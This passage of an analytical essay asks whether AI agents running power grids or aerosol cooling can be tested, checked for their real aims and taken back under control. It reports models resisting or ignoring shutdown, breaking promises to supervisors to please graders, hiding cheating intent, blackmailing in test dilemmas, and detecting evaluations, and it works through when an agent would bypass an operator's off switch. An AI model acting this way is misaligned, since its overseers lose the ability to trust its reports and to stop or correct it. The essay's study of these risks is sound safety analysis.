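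Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and offered no permitted way to succeed. When Anthropic built one later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% to 39% for four earlier models and about a third for two newer ones. Anyone who had judged Mythos 5 by the earlier models' record would have badly underestimated the risk.

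The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The re-run was also a simulation. Whenever a model did serious harm in it, in its reasoning it treated the situation as at least partly fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

The incidents matter for a grid agent because it would practise mostly in simulators. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulated settings may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation when they are unsure. Suppose an agent has met the same combination of freeze and line failures a thousand times in simulation, and it happens once in reality. Going by frequency alone, the agent should be 99.9% confident that the real emergency is an exercise. More testing would increase that confidence, so the agent has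 to act as carefully in an exercise as it would on a live grid.

Models can also correctly suspect that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rank the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. Newer models have since replaced them, and if the trend has continued, current ones are better at recognising tests.

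Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which doesn't show that they raise the question unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. The transcripts were chats and coding sessions, not control-room work. However, there is some evidence that behaviour does change. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. The paper adds that models may recognise a test without mentioning it.

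A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore bias the results in either direction. The model might behave more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and that any safety argument based on the test take this into account.

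### Simulators, hard tests and staged release

The obvious way to avoid a 30,000-year wait is to simulate those years. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their flight-control target would take over a million years for a program that acts ten times a second, but only 1.3 years for one that acts once a day. The exception didn't help with aircraft, but it could help with a grid. If an agent makes a decision for every five minutes of grid time and takes two seconds over each, it needs about 58 hours for a simulated year, and a thousand computers could simulate 30,000 years in 73 days.

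Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after nearly two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt had moved to whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that marks the results. Both doubts are serious for a grid agent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would cause a disaster once a century. This alone contributes

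0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

a year, which uses up the whole allowance, however many simulated years the agent survives. A simulator built before 2025 could easily have left out a collapse like the Iberian one.

Test results can also be graded wrongly. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% once the model's written reasoning was removed, because that reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

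Engineers can run far fewer simulations if they test the dangerous conditions directly. If a disaster could happen only in a freeze that comes once in 200 years, an agent that fails in one such freeze out of 50 would cause an average of one disaster every 10,000 years. By the rule of three, 150 simulated freezes without a failure would support the claim that the agent fails no more often than that.

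Concentrating tests on dangerous conditions works if the engineers know which conditions those are. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually fails because of an obscure combination of events, rather than because some recognisable stress was too high. A test programme full of winter freezes would have missed the conditions that blacked out Spain and Portugal around midday in late April. Another AI could search for combinations that make the agent fail, and would probably find many that engineers wouldn't think of. But if the search finds none, engineers still can't calculate a failure rate from it, because it doesn't sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur.

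Staged release moves some of the testing from simulation to the real grid. An agent could run one district, then a region, then the country, with each stage starting only after a period without failures in the one before. Littlewood and Strigini mention accepting a looser standard early in a system's life, and say that this should be a political decision about acceptable risk. Staged release should catch ordinary mistakes while they can do little damage. It would miss faults that exist only at full scale, such as a cascade across the whole grid or a shortage in which every neighbour's agent tries to import power at once.

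Engineers can also design the system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. In the early 1990s Britain's nuclear inspectors advised against assuming that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so greater reliability required separate protection. If a grid agent creates a dangerous situation once in 100 years, and the protection fails in one such situation out of 100, disasters happen once in 10,000 years. About 300 years without a dangerous situation would support the first figure, and 300 trials of the protection without a failure would support the second. Simulators could supply most of those years and trials. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the agent doesn't tend to cause the situations that the protection handles badly. On the Iberian grid, some of the protective settings contributed to the problem.

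### Results that would settle the question

Near misses offer the best check on a grid simulator because they are much more common than blackouts. Before an agent goes live, its developers could publish how many times a year they expect the frequency or voltage to come close to its limits, and in what circumstances. If the real grid matched those predictions for several years and across several updates, that would be some reason to trust the simulator's predictions of rarer events. A near miss of a kind the simulator had never produced would be strong evidence against relying on it.

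Engineers could also build a simulator without using any information from certain past blackouts, then test whether it reproduces them. Even if it reproduced ten out of ten, by the same arithmetic as before it could still be missing up to 26% of the ways a grid can fail.

A grid company could check whether an agent behaves differently in tests by feeding it live data and randomly choosing which of its orders to carry out. A simulator would supply the consequences of the others, so the agent couldn't easily tell which orders had been carried out. If the agent made the same choices in both conditions over thousands of hours when the grid was under stress, and couldn't tell the conditions apart when asked, its test results would be much more trustworthy. A clear difference in its choices would cast doubt on every simulated year in its record.

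Someone who wants proof could reasonably conclude from good results on all three that an agent would cause fewer blackouts than people do. Those results would not establish a rate of one disaster in 10,000 years unless separate protection provided much of the risk reduction.

The closest thing to a fair test of aerosol injection is a large volcanic eruption, which also puts reflective particles into the stratosphere. Modellers can publish a forecast soon afterwards and compare it with what happens. After Pinatubo erupted in 1991, they forecast about half a degree of global cooling, and the forecast was roughly correct. But the particles were mostly gone within two or three years, so the eruption couldn't show what decades of injections would do to a monsoon.

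## Whether an AI's real aims can be checked

An AI can pass every test for the wrong reason. Researchers once trained a program to play a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end. Aiming for the coin and aiming for the right-hand end would have produced the same behaviour in training, so nobody could have told from a perfect record which aim the program had learned.

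People settle doubts about a human expert's aims by asking about motives. Researchers can test whether an AI has an aim in a narrower sense, meaning that its choices keep favouring the same outcome when circumstances change. Evidence can come from the model's behaviour, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the numbers inside its network.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

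Developers train most capable models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever the grader scores highly, which is called reward-seeking. These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model for reward-seeking by changing what it believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers about what the grader rewards, and trained the model further on them. Telling the model directly wouldn't have worked well, because it might have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't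 copy its behaviour from them.

A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and a rival authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version of the conflict and compared them:

gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, rival prefers f),

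where R is the share of attempts in which the copy does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the experiments concerned trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. A more serious one tested the honesty of versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool. It could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

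| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column of results, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The late version still usually broke its promise, but it had done so about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to be dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

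Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. On coding style, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later versions had only been better at absorbing documents, their response to every authority should have grown.

The researchers had also tried the method on models they had trained to please one authority. It usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a difference in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the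 other.

This is good evidence that a model can acquire the wrong aim without anyone intending it, but it comes from one training run of an older model that had received no safety training, and the tasks were short. A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a model might show no gap simply because it hadn't absorbed them.

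The method can only compare authorities that somebody thought to include. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. For example, a grid agent might favour whatever makes the company likely to keep using it. That would usually mean producing good schedules, but it might also mean hiding a week of poor results.

### Which aims training favours

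Researchers are also trying to predict a model's aims from how it was trained. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

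A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Say a habit that suits one kind of task starts out ten times as common as reward-seeking, and that each round of training in which a strategy pays off multiplies its frequency by 1.1 relative to strategies that don't. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, both have grown equally and the habit is still ten times as common. Now split the 100 rounds among ten kinds of task that each need a different habit. Each habit pays off in only ten rounds and grows by a factor of

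1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6,

while reward-seeking pays off in all of them and grows by

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800.

In this calculation, reward-seeking ends up more than 500 times as common as any one habit. The figure depends on the assumption that learning to please the grader on one task carries over completely to the others, which is probably an overestimate.

*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough. There is some evidence that this kind of forecasting works on real models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, based on how common they were beforehand and how much reward they earned. It compared these predictions with 318 training runs and reports that the predictions accurately captured how changes to the reward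 suppressed misbehaviour.

Engineers would want a grid agent to practise on many simulated grids, with different weather and faults, because narrow practice would leave it unable to handle an unfamiliar emergency. But if the prediction is right, that variety would also make training more likely to produce an agent that aims at its score.

These forecasts can't distinguish between two aims that always receive the same reward. In the toy calculation, strategies rewarded at the same rate keep their initial proportions. If the simulator's emissions meters are always accurate, then lowering emissions and lowering reported emissions score the same, and reinforcement learning doesn't favour either. The outcome then depends on what the model learned before this training.

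### What a model writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes reveals a lot about their aims. In one of the transcripts Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices that a grader is rewarding even ones. It writes that it will ignore the user, and gives an even number. An admission like this is strong evidence of what the model is aiming for, since nothing in the task called for it.

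A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it doesn't reveal an aim than when it does. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning a grader in its reasoning.

Training can also widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but mostly hid its intention, so anyone reading only its reasoning would have thought its behaviour had greatly improved. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong training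 pressure on models' written reasoning.

A grid company could easily do the same thing with good intentions. If its staff found the agent writing that a schedule would look good in the quarterly report, they would want to train it to stop writing such things. The training might succeed without changing the agent's preference for schedules that look good, and the staff would then have lost the best sign of that preference.

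Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A dispatch agent might still have to write out a long plan for December's carbon budget, but it could choose between two similar power stations without writing out any reasoning.

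### Reading the network itself

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. As a network works, it computes millions of numbers called activations. The simplest way to read them is with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where the a's are activations and researchers choose the w's so that the score is high when some feature is present, such as a task that would be easy to cheat on, and low when it is absent.

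Such methods can reveal things that a model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither its instructions nor its writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes detected different internal patterns for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than the probe reading alone because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

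A probe finds only what its makers trained it to find, but newer tools are more open-ended. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did, though they present the work as preliminary. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. These translations are easy to read, but people still have to check that they are accurate.

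These tools are far from being able to certify an AI's aim. A competent dispatch agent has to track both actual and reported emissions, whichever it is trying to lower, so finding either concept in its network reveals little about its aim. An inspector would need to know which one determines the agent's choices, and whether it would still do so in a kind of cold spell the agent has never encountered.

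Checking an AI's real aims for every situation would mean reading its network as engineers read a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call this an ambitious hope in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and they study it in a model with a single layer. It is difficult partly because networks pack many concepts into limited space. This can create strong connections between parts that never work together in practice, so the connections alone don't show which ones matter.

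Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more immediate goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems they could help with directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour as it happens and tracing its causes. Such work could help a grid company after a near miss, but it wouldn't allow a minister to certify an agent as safe before it took over.

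### How far good training carries over

Developers could worry less about checking an AI's aims if they could reliably instil good ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several ways to do this on older Claude models. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

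| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% or less |

The advice examples looked least like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. They also gave the best overall result in a broader audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the test-like examples had brought no improvement. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can work better than demonstrating the action. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable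 AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey was more pessimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising his experience as a researcher rather than reporting an experiment, but his assessment covers newer models than the ones Kutasov and colleagues studied.

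The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* reports the methods that worked best after many attempts, and its second row shows training that barely carried over even to a similar test. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may belong to the Claude character and not to the whole model. This is a warning for anyone who adapts a general model to run a grid, since a grid company would probably give its agent its own name and role.

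Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A grid agent's training could reward cheating if its score came from faulty meters. Chen and colleagues tested remedies for faults that researchers already knew how to measure, but nobody has a standard test for an agent that aims for the wrong total.

### Low emissions or low reported emissions

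Suppose two gas plants could each supply the next 1,000 megawatt-hours, and plant A's emissions meter reads low.

| | Reported CO₂ (tonnes) | Actual CO₂ (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 350 | 450 |
| Plant B | 400 | 400 |

An agent that aims at low emissions should run plant B, and one that aims at low reported emissions should run plant A. They would choose the same plant if every meter were accurate, as on an ordinary day, or if neither agent knew about the faulty meter.

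Asking the agent which total it cares about wouldn't help much, because both kinds of agent would have reason to give the answer ministers want. Engineers could adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used by making two copies of the agent and training one to believe that plant A's meter reads low and the other to believe that plant B's does. An agent that aims for low reported emissions would move towards whichever plant it thought had the faulty meter, and an agent that aims for low actual emissions would move away from it. Comparing the two copies would cancel out any general preference for one of the plants.

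The instructions would have to be clear that ministers want actual emissions to fall. Otherwise an obedient agent might run plant A because the legal cap applies to reported emissions. The agent would then be doing what it was told, and the fault would be a badly chosen goal, which is the problem Russell describes.

The agent might also run plant B because it expects an auditor to compare the meter with the plant's fuel bills. It would still be aiming for low reported emissions, but with a better idea of what the final report will contain. The engineers would therefore need to vary its beliefs about the audit too.

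| What the agent believes | Agent that aims at low emissions | Agent that aims at low reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A's meter reads low, and an audit will correct the figures | Runs B | Runs B |
| Plant A's meter reads low, and nobody will ever correct the figures | Runs B | Runs A |

Only the second row separates the two. Engineers could also ask the agent to rank maintenance jobs. Repairing plant A's meter would raise reported emissions by 100 tonnes for every 1,000 megawatt-hours the plant generates, without changing its actual emissions. An agent that wants low emissions should ask for the repair, because it can't plan well with a bad meter.

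If the agent knew what ministers wanted and still kept running plant B when it expected an audit and plant A when it didn't, that would be close to decisive evidence that it aims to make the report look good. No record of falling emissions should persuade anyone otherwise.

The opposite result would take much more work to establish. The agent would have to make the same choices whatever it believed about audits, in hundreds of situations involving faulty meters, imported coal power, hospitals' diesel generators and so on. By the rule of three, 300 varied situations without a lapse would suggest that it lapses in fewer than 1% of situations like those. The engineers would also need to show that the agent actually held each belief, for instance by checking that it predicted the audited figures correctly.

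The inspectors would need testing as well. Another team could train some agents to lower actual emissions and others to lower reported emissions, then give them to the inspectors unlabelled. If the inspectors identified all 60 agents with the wrong aim without rejecting many of the good ones, they would probably miss fewer than 5% of such agents. Finally, researchers could separately alter the real agent's internal representations of actual and reported emissions. If the agent has the right aim, its schedules should change when they alter its representation of actual emissions and stay the same when they alter only that of reported emissions.

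If all of these checks gave favourable results, it would be reasonable to conclude that the agent aims at low emissions on this grid. That conclusion would hold only until the company replaced the model. Researchers have done some of this work, such as recovering aims they had planted and changing behaviour by suppressing a representation. But planted aims may be easier to find than aims that emerge over a long training run, and an agent that runs a grid for a year is very different from a model doing short coding tasks.

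A company could also make the distinction matter less by improving its meters. If the reported figure is accurate and neither agent can influence it, both would run the same plants. The agent's aim matters most for poorly measured emissions, such as those from the hospital generators that start when it cuts the power.

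## Whether control can be taken back

A grid company could accept more doubt about an agent's aims and reliability if it could remove the agent as soon as something went wrong. Suppose a good agent would save the company £1 million a week and a bad one would cost it £10 million a week, over ten years, or 520 weeks. If the company can spot a bad agent and replace it within four weeks, a mistake costs £40 million and a success earns £520 million. Handing over the job then pays, on average, if the chance that the agent is good exceeds

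40 / (40 + 520) ≈ 7%.

If the company can never take the job back, a mistake costs £5.2 billion, and the required chance rises to

5,200 / (5,200 + 520) ≈ 91%.

The argument works only for harm that builds up slowly enough for somebody to notice and act. A blackout in the agent's first week could kill people, and removing the agent afterwards wouldn't help them. The company also has to be able to take control back. It might be unable to because stopping the agent is dangerous, nobody remembers how to do the job, or the agent resists.

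### Termination shock

If aircraft suddenly stopped releasing aerosols, the warming that the particles had masked would come back quickly. Climate scientists call this termination shock.

McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated a programme that began in 2035, under very high emissions, and stopped abruptly in 2060. Over the next 20 years the planet warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. Summers on land warmed at 3.3°C per decade for the first five years. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, compared 11 climate models after 50 years of simulated cooling by a dimmed Sun. In the decade after the cooling stopped, the models warmed on average four times as fast as in runs without cooling, with a range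 of 2.4 to 7 times.

These simulations assume a great deal of cooling that stops permanently, so they are close to the worst case. The danger also depends on how long a programme has been running. *The Geoengineering Put*, an economic model from 2026, assumes that the masked warming returns when the cooling stops, and that the damage grows faster than the amount of masked warming. A programme that people could safely stop in its fifth year might be very dangerous to stop in its fortieth.

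Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argued that researchers had studied the damage from termination shock while mostly ignoring how likely it was. A shock requires cooling that is large, that stops suddenly and that stays off for many months. They estimated that about half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade after a sudden stop. If people will accept at most 0.2°C of extra warming in a decade, a programme could therefore stop overnight as long as it was providing no more than

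0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4°C

of cooling. A larger programme could end safely if it wound down slowly enough. At 0.2°C per decade, removing 1°C of cooling would take 50 years.

Many climate scientists remain worried. According to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valerie Masson-Delmotte warned in The Guardian in June 2026 that nobody could let a cooling programme lapse once it had begun. Parker and Irvine had already rejected the common claim that cooling, once started, can never stop. These positions are closer than they sound, because phasing out a large programme slowly still means running it for decades.

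### Backup aircraft

An interruption to stratospheric aerosol injection would do little harm at first. Parker and Irvine calculated that 92% of the particles would remain after a month, and that it would take more than eight months for the amount to fall by half. The oceans would also take time to warm. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, citing *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, reports that a large programme would lose about 20% of its cooling in a one-year gap, and that the cooling would soon recover once flights resumed.

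Anyone with spare aircraft could therefore resume the cooling. Parker and Irvine proposed that several countries keep backup equipment at scattered sites. They estimated that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. By their figures, resuming the cooling would cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output only if world output fell by over 90%. They concluded that only a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, could force a shock on a well-designed system.

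In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued that this was far too hopeful about politics. She replied that governments have failed to take climate measures they could easily afford, so the low cost of a backup doesn't show that anyone would maintain it. Scattered equipment would need companies and rival states to cooperate for decades, perhaps centuries. Worse, a country with its own backup fleet might gain control of the world's temperature by sabotaging the main fleet. Parker and Irvine had accepted that governments might not build the robust system they described. They also admitted that if it were built, countries harmed by the cooling might be unable to end it.

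Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long commitment. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each year, the chance of failure within a century is about 63%.

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, estimated how much risk of failure would be tolerable if the world never cut its emissions. If the masked warming returned within a few years of a failure, cooling was worthwhile only when the yearly risk of failure stayed below about 0.5%. If it returned over 20 years, the limit rose to 4.5%. They describe some of their damage figures as speculative, so the exact limits deserve little weight. They also count only permanent failures, which a working backup is meant to prevent. Governments can therefore use the result to judge how good the backup has to be, but it doesn't refute the case for having one.

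Termination shock makes it hard to end the cooling, but a committee could take the job away from an AI while the cooling continued. If it lost confidence in the AI that chose the doses, it could keep the aircraft flying at the last accepted dose while it decided what to do, then switch to the simple feedback rule that researchers have tested in simulations. Months of delay would matter little, so in this respect aerosol cooling is one of the easier jobs to take back.

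Backup aircraft wouldn't help, though, if they took their orders from the same faulty AI. Parker and Irvine noted that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once, and a shared controller would make that easier. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues warn in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks* (2026) that automated monitoring and response could also speed up decisions and fail in new ways that complicate human oversight. A committee that let an AI adjust the dose every day would give up much of the time that makes this job easy to reverse.

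### Operators who are out of practice

Taking back a power grid is harder because somebody or something has to run it immediately. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why control-room operators may no longer be able to. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, so years of watching a machine may leave even an experienced operator out of practice. The machine also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when operators need the most skill.

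Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by hand, which later generations would never acquire. A reliable agent makes this worse because dispatchers rarely have to take over. If a control room employs 30 dispatchers and a single dispatcher has to take over twice a year, each will do so about once in 15 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training people.

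Later measurements support parts of this account. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed, and a grid dispatcher's job consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

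Skills may also fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% over the three months afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Neither study tested dispatchers, but they give a grid company little reason to assume that its staff would be an exception.

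Even a fully skilled dispatcher would need time to understand the state of the grid. Bainbridge observed that plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for what the process was doing. The Iberian grid collapsed in 24 seconds. The first fallback therefore has to be another machine that is already running and keeps the power on while people work out what has happened.

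The fallback has to start from whatever state the agent leaves the grid in. An agent that saved money by running with very little spare capacity might keep the grid stable itself but hand it over in a state that conventional software couldn't manage. To guard against this, the company could simulate losing the agent before accepting each five-minute schedule, and reject the schedule if the fallback couldn't maintain the power supply for the next hour. This would make electricity more expensive, which would reduce the saving that justified using the agent.

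### The off-switch game

An AI might have a reason to prevent people from taking control back, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the AI has been switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The AI would have this reason even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would leave its off switch enabled. They modelled the problem as an assistance game in which the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

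The calculation works like the one for coal imports. If the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting for a well-informed person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The proof that such a robot has no reason to resist being switched off assumes that the person always chooses correctly. Say she instead makes the wrong choice with probability r. When she is wrong, she blocks the good action, which is worth 0, and allows the bad one, which contributes 0.2 × (−20) = −4 to the average. Waiting is then worth

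(1 − r) × 8 + r × (−4) = 8 − 12r.

If she errs 10% of the time, the expected value of deferring to her is 6.8, still well above the 4 from ignoring her. If she errs more than one time in three, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself.

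| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

On an automated grid, the agent would likely become more confident as it gathered data, while the dispatchers would likely lose practice and make more mistakes. An agent that was 99% sure of its schedule would have reason to bypass a dispatcher who was wrong one time in 20.

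People want an off switch mainly for cases in which the agent is wrong about itself. Bypassing the person at the switch would be right if the agent's confidence were justified, but an overconfident agent would do the same calculation and reach the same answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume a machine that is trying to do what the person wants. An agent that had learned to aim for a high score would usually score lower if it were switched off, however wise the person at the switch. The game is therefore a good argument for building machines that are unsure of their goals, but a company can't rely on that argument unless it has checked that its agent is such a machine.

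### Whether current models stop when told to

Models usually, but not always, stop when people tell them to. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, inserting stop requests at different points in recorded coding and computer tasks. They gave seven models a way to check whether each request really came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in the three settings. Four of the models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for a small open model.

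Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. They mostly gave ordinary reasons, such as doubting the request, putting the task first or having nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one. In most of the failures on the two standard benchmarks, the model issued its next command without openly refusing, so a company that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

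When Fable 5 couldn't check a request, its failure rate in one setting rose from 0% to 23%, though this came from a smaller set of tests. Obeying every stop request isn't a safe alternative, because an intruder could send one and shut down a grid agent during a freeze. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in the files that models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32 and Fable 5 for one.

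These results are encouraging for the better models, but they come from coding tasks in which stopping did very little harm. Newer models have already replaced several of those tested. An agent that expected stopping to cause a blackout would have a much stronger reason to continue, and its expectation would sometimes be correct.

A company doesn't need the agent's consent to take back control. In Google's data centres, the ordinary control system could simply stop following the AI's instructions. A grid company could build the same kind of switch on separate equipment. This would be much better protection than good behaviour in tests, as long as the agent couldn't tamper with the switch or talk an operator out of using it. The agent could still unintentionally make the switch too risky to use, by leaving the grid in a state that only it could manage.

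### Trials of taking control back

A grid company could test its fallback by switching the agent off without warning at random moments, first in a simulator and then on the real grid, and checking whether the conventional software and the dispatchers kept frequency and voltage within limits. By the rule of three, 150 switch-offs without a failure would suggest that fewer than 2% of switch-offs fail under similar conditions. The company would have to test severe freezes in the simulator, since nobody should switch off a working agent during a real one.

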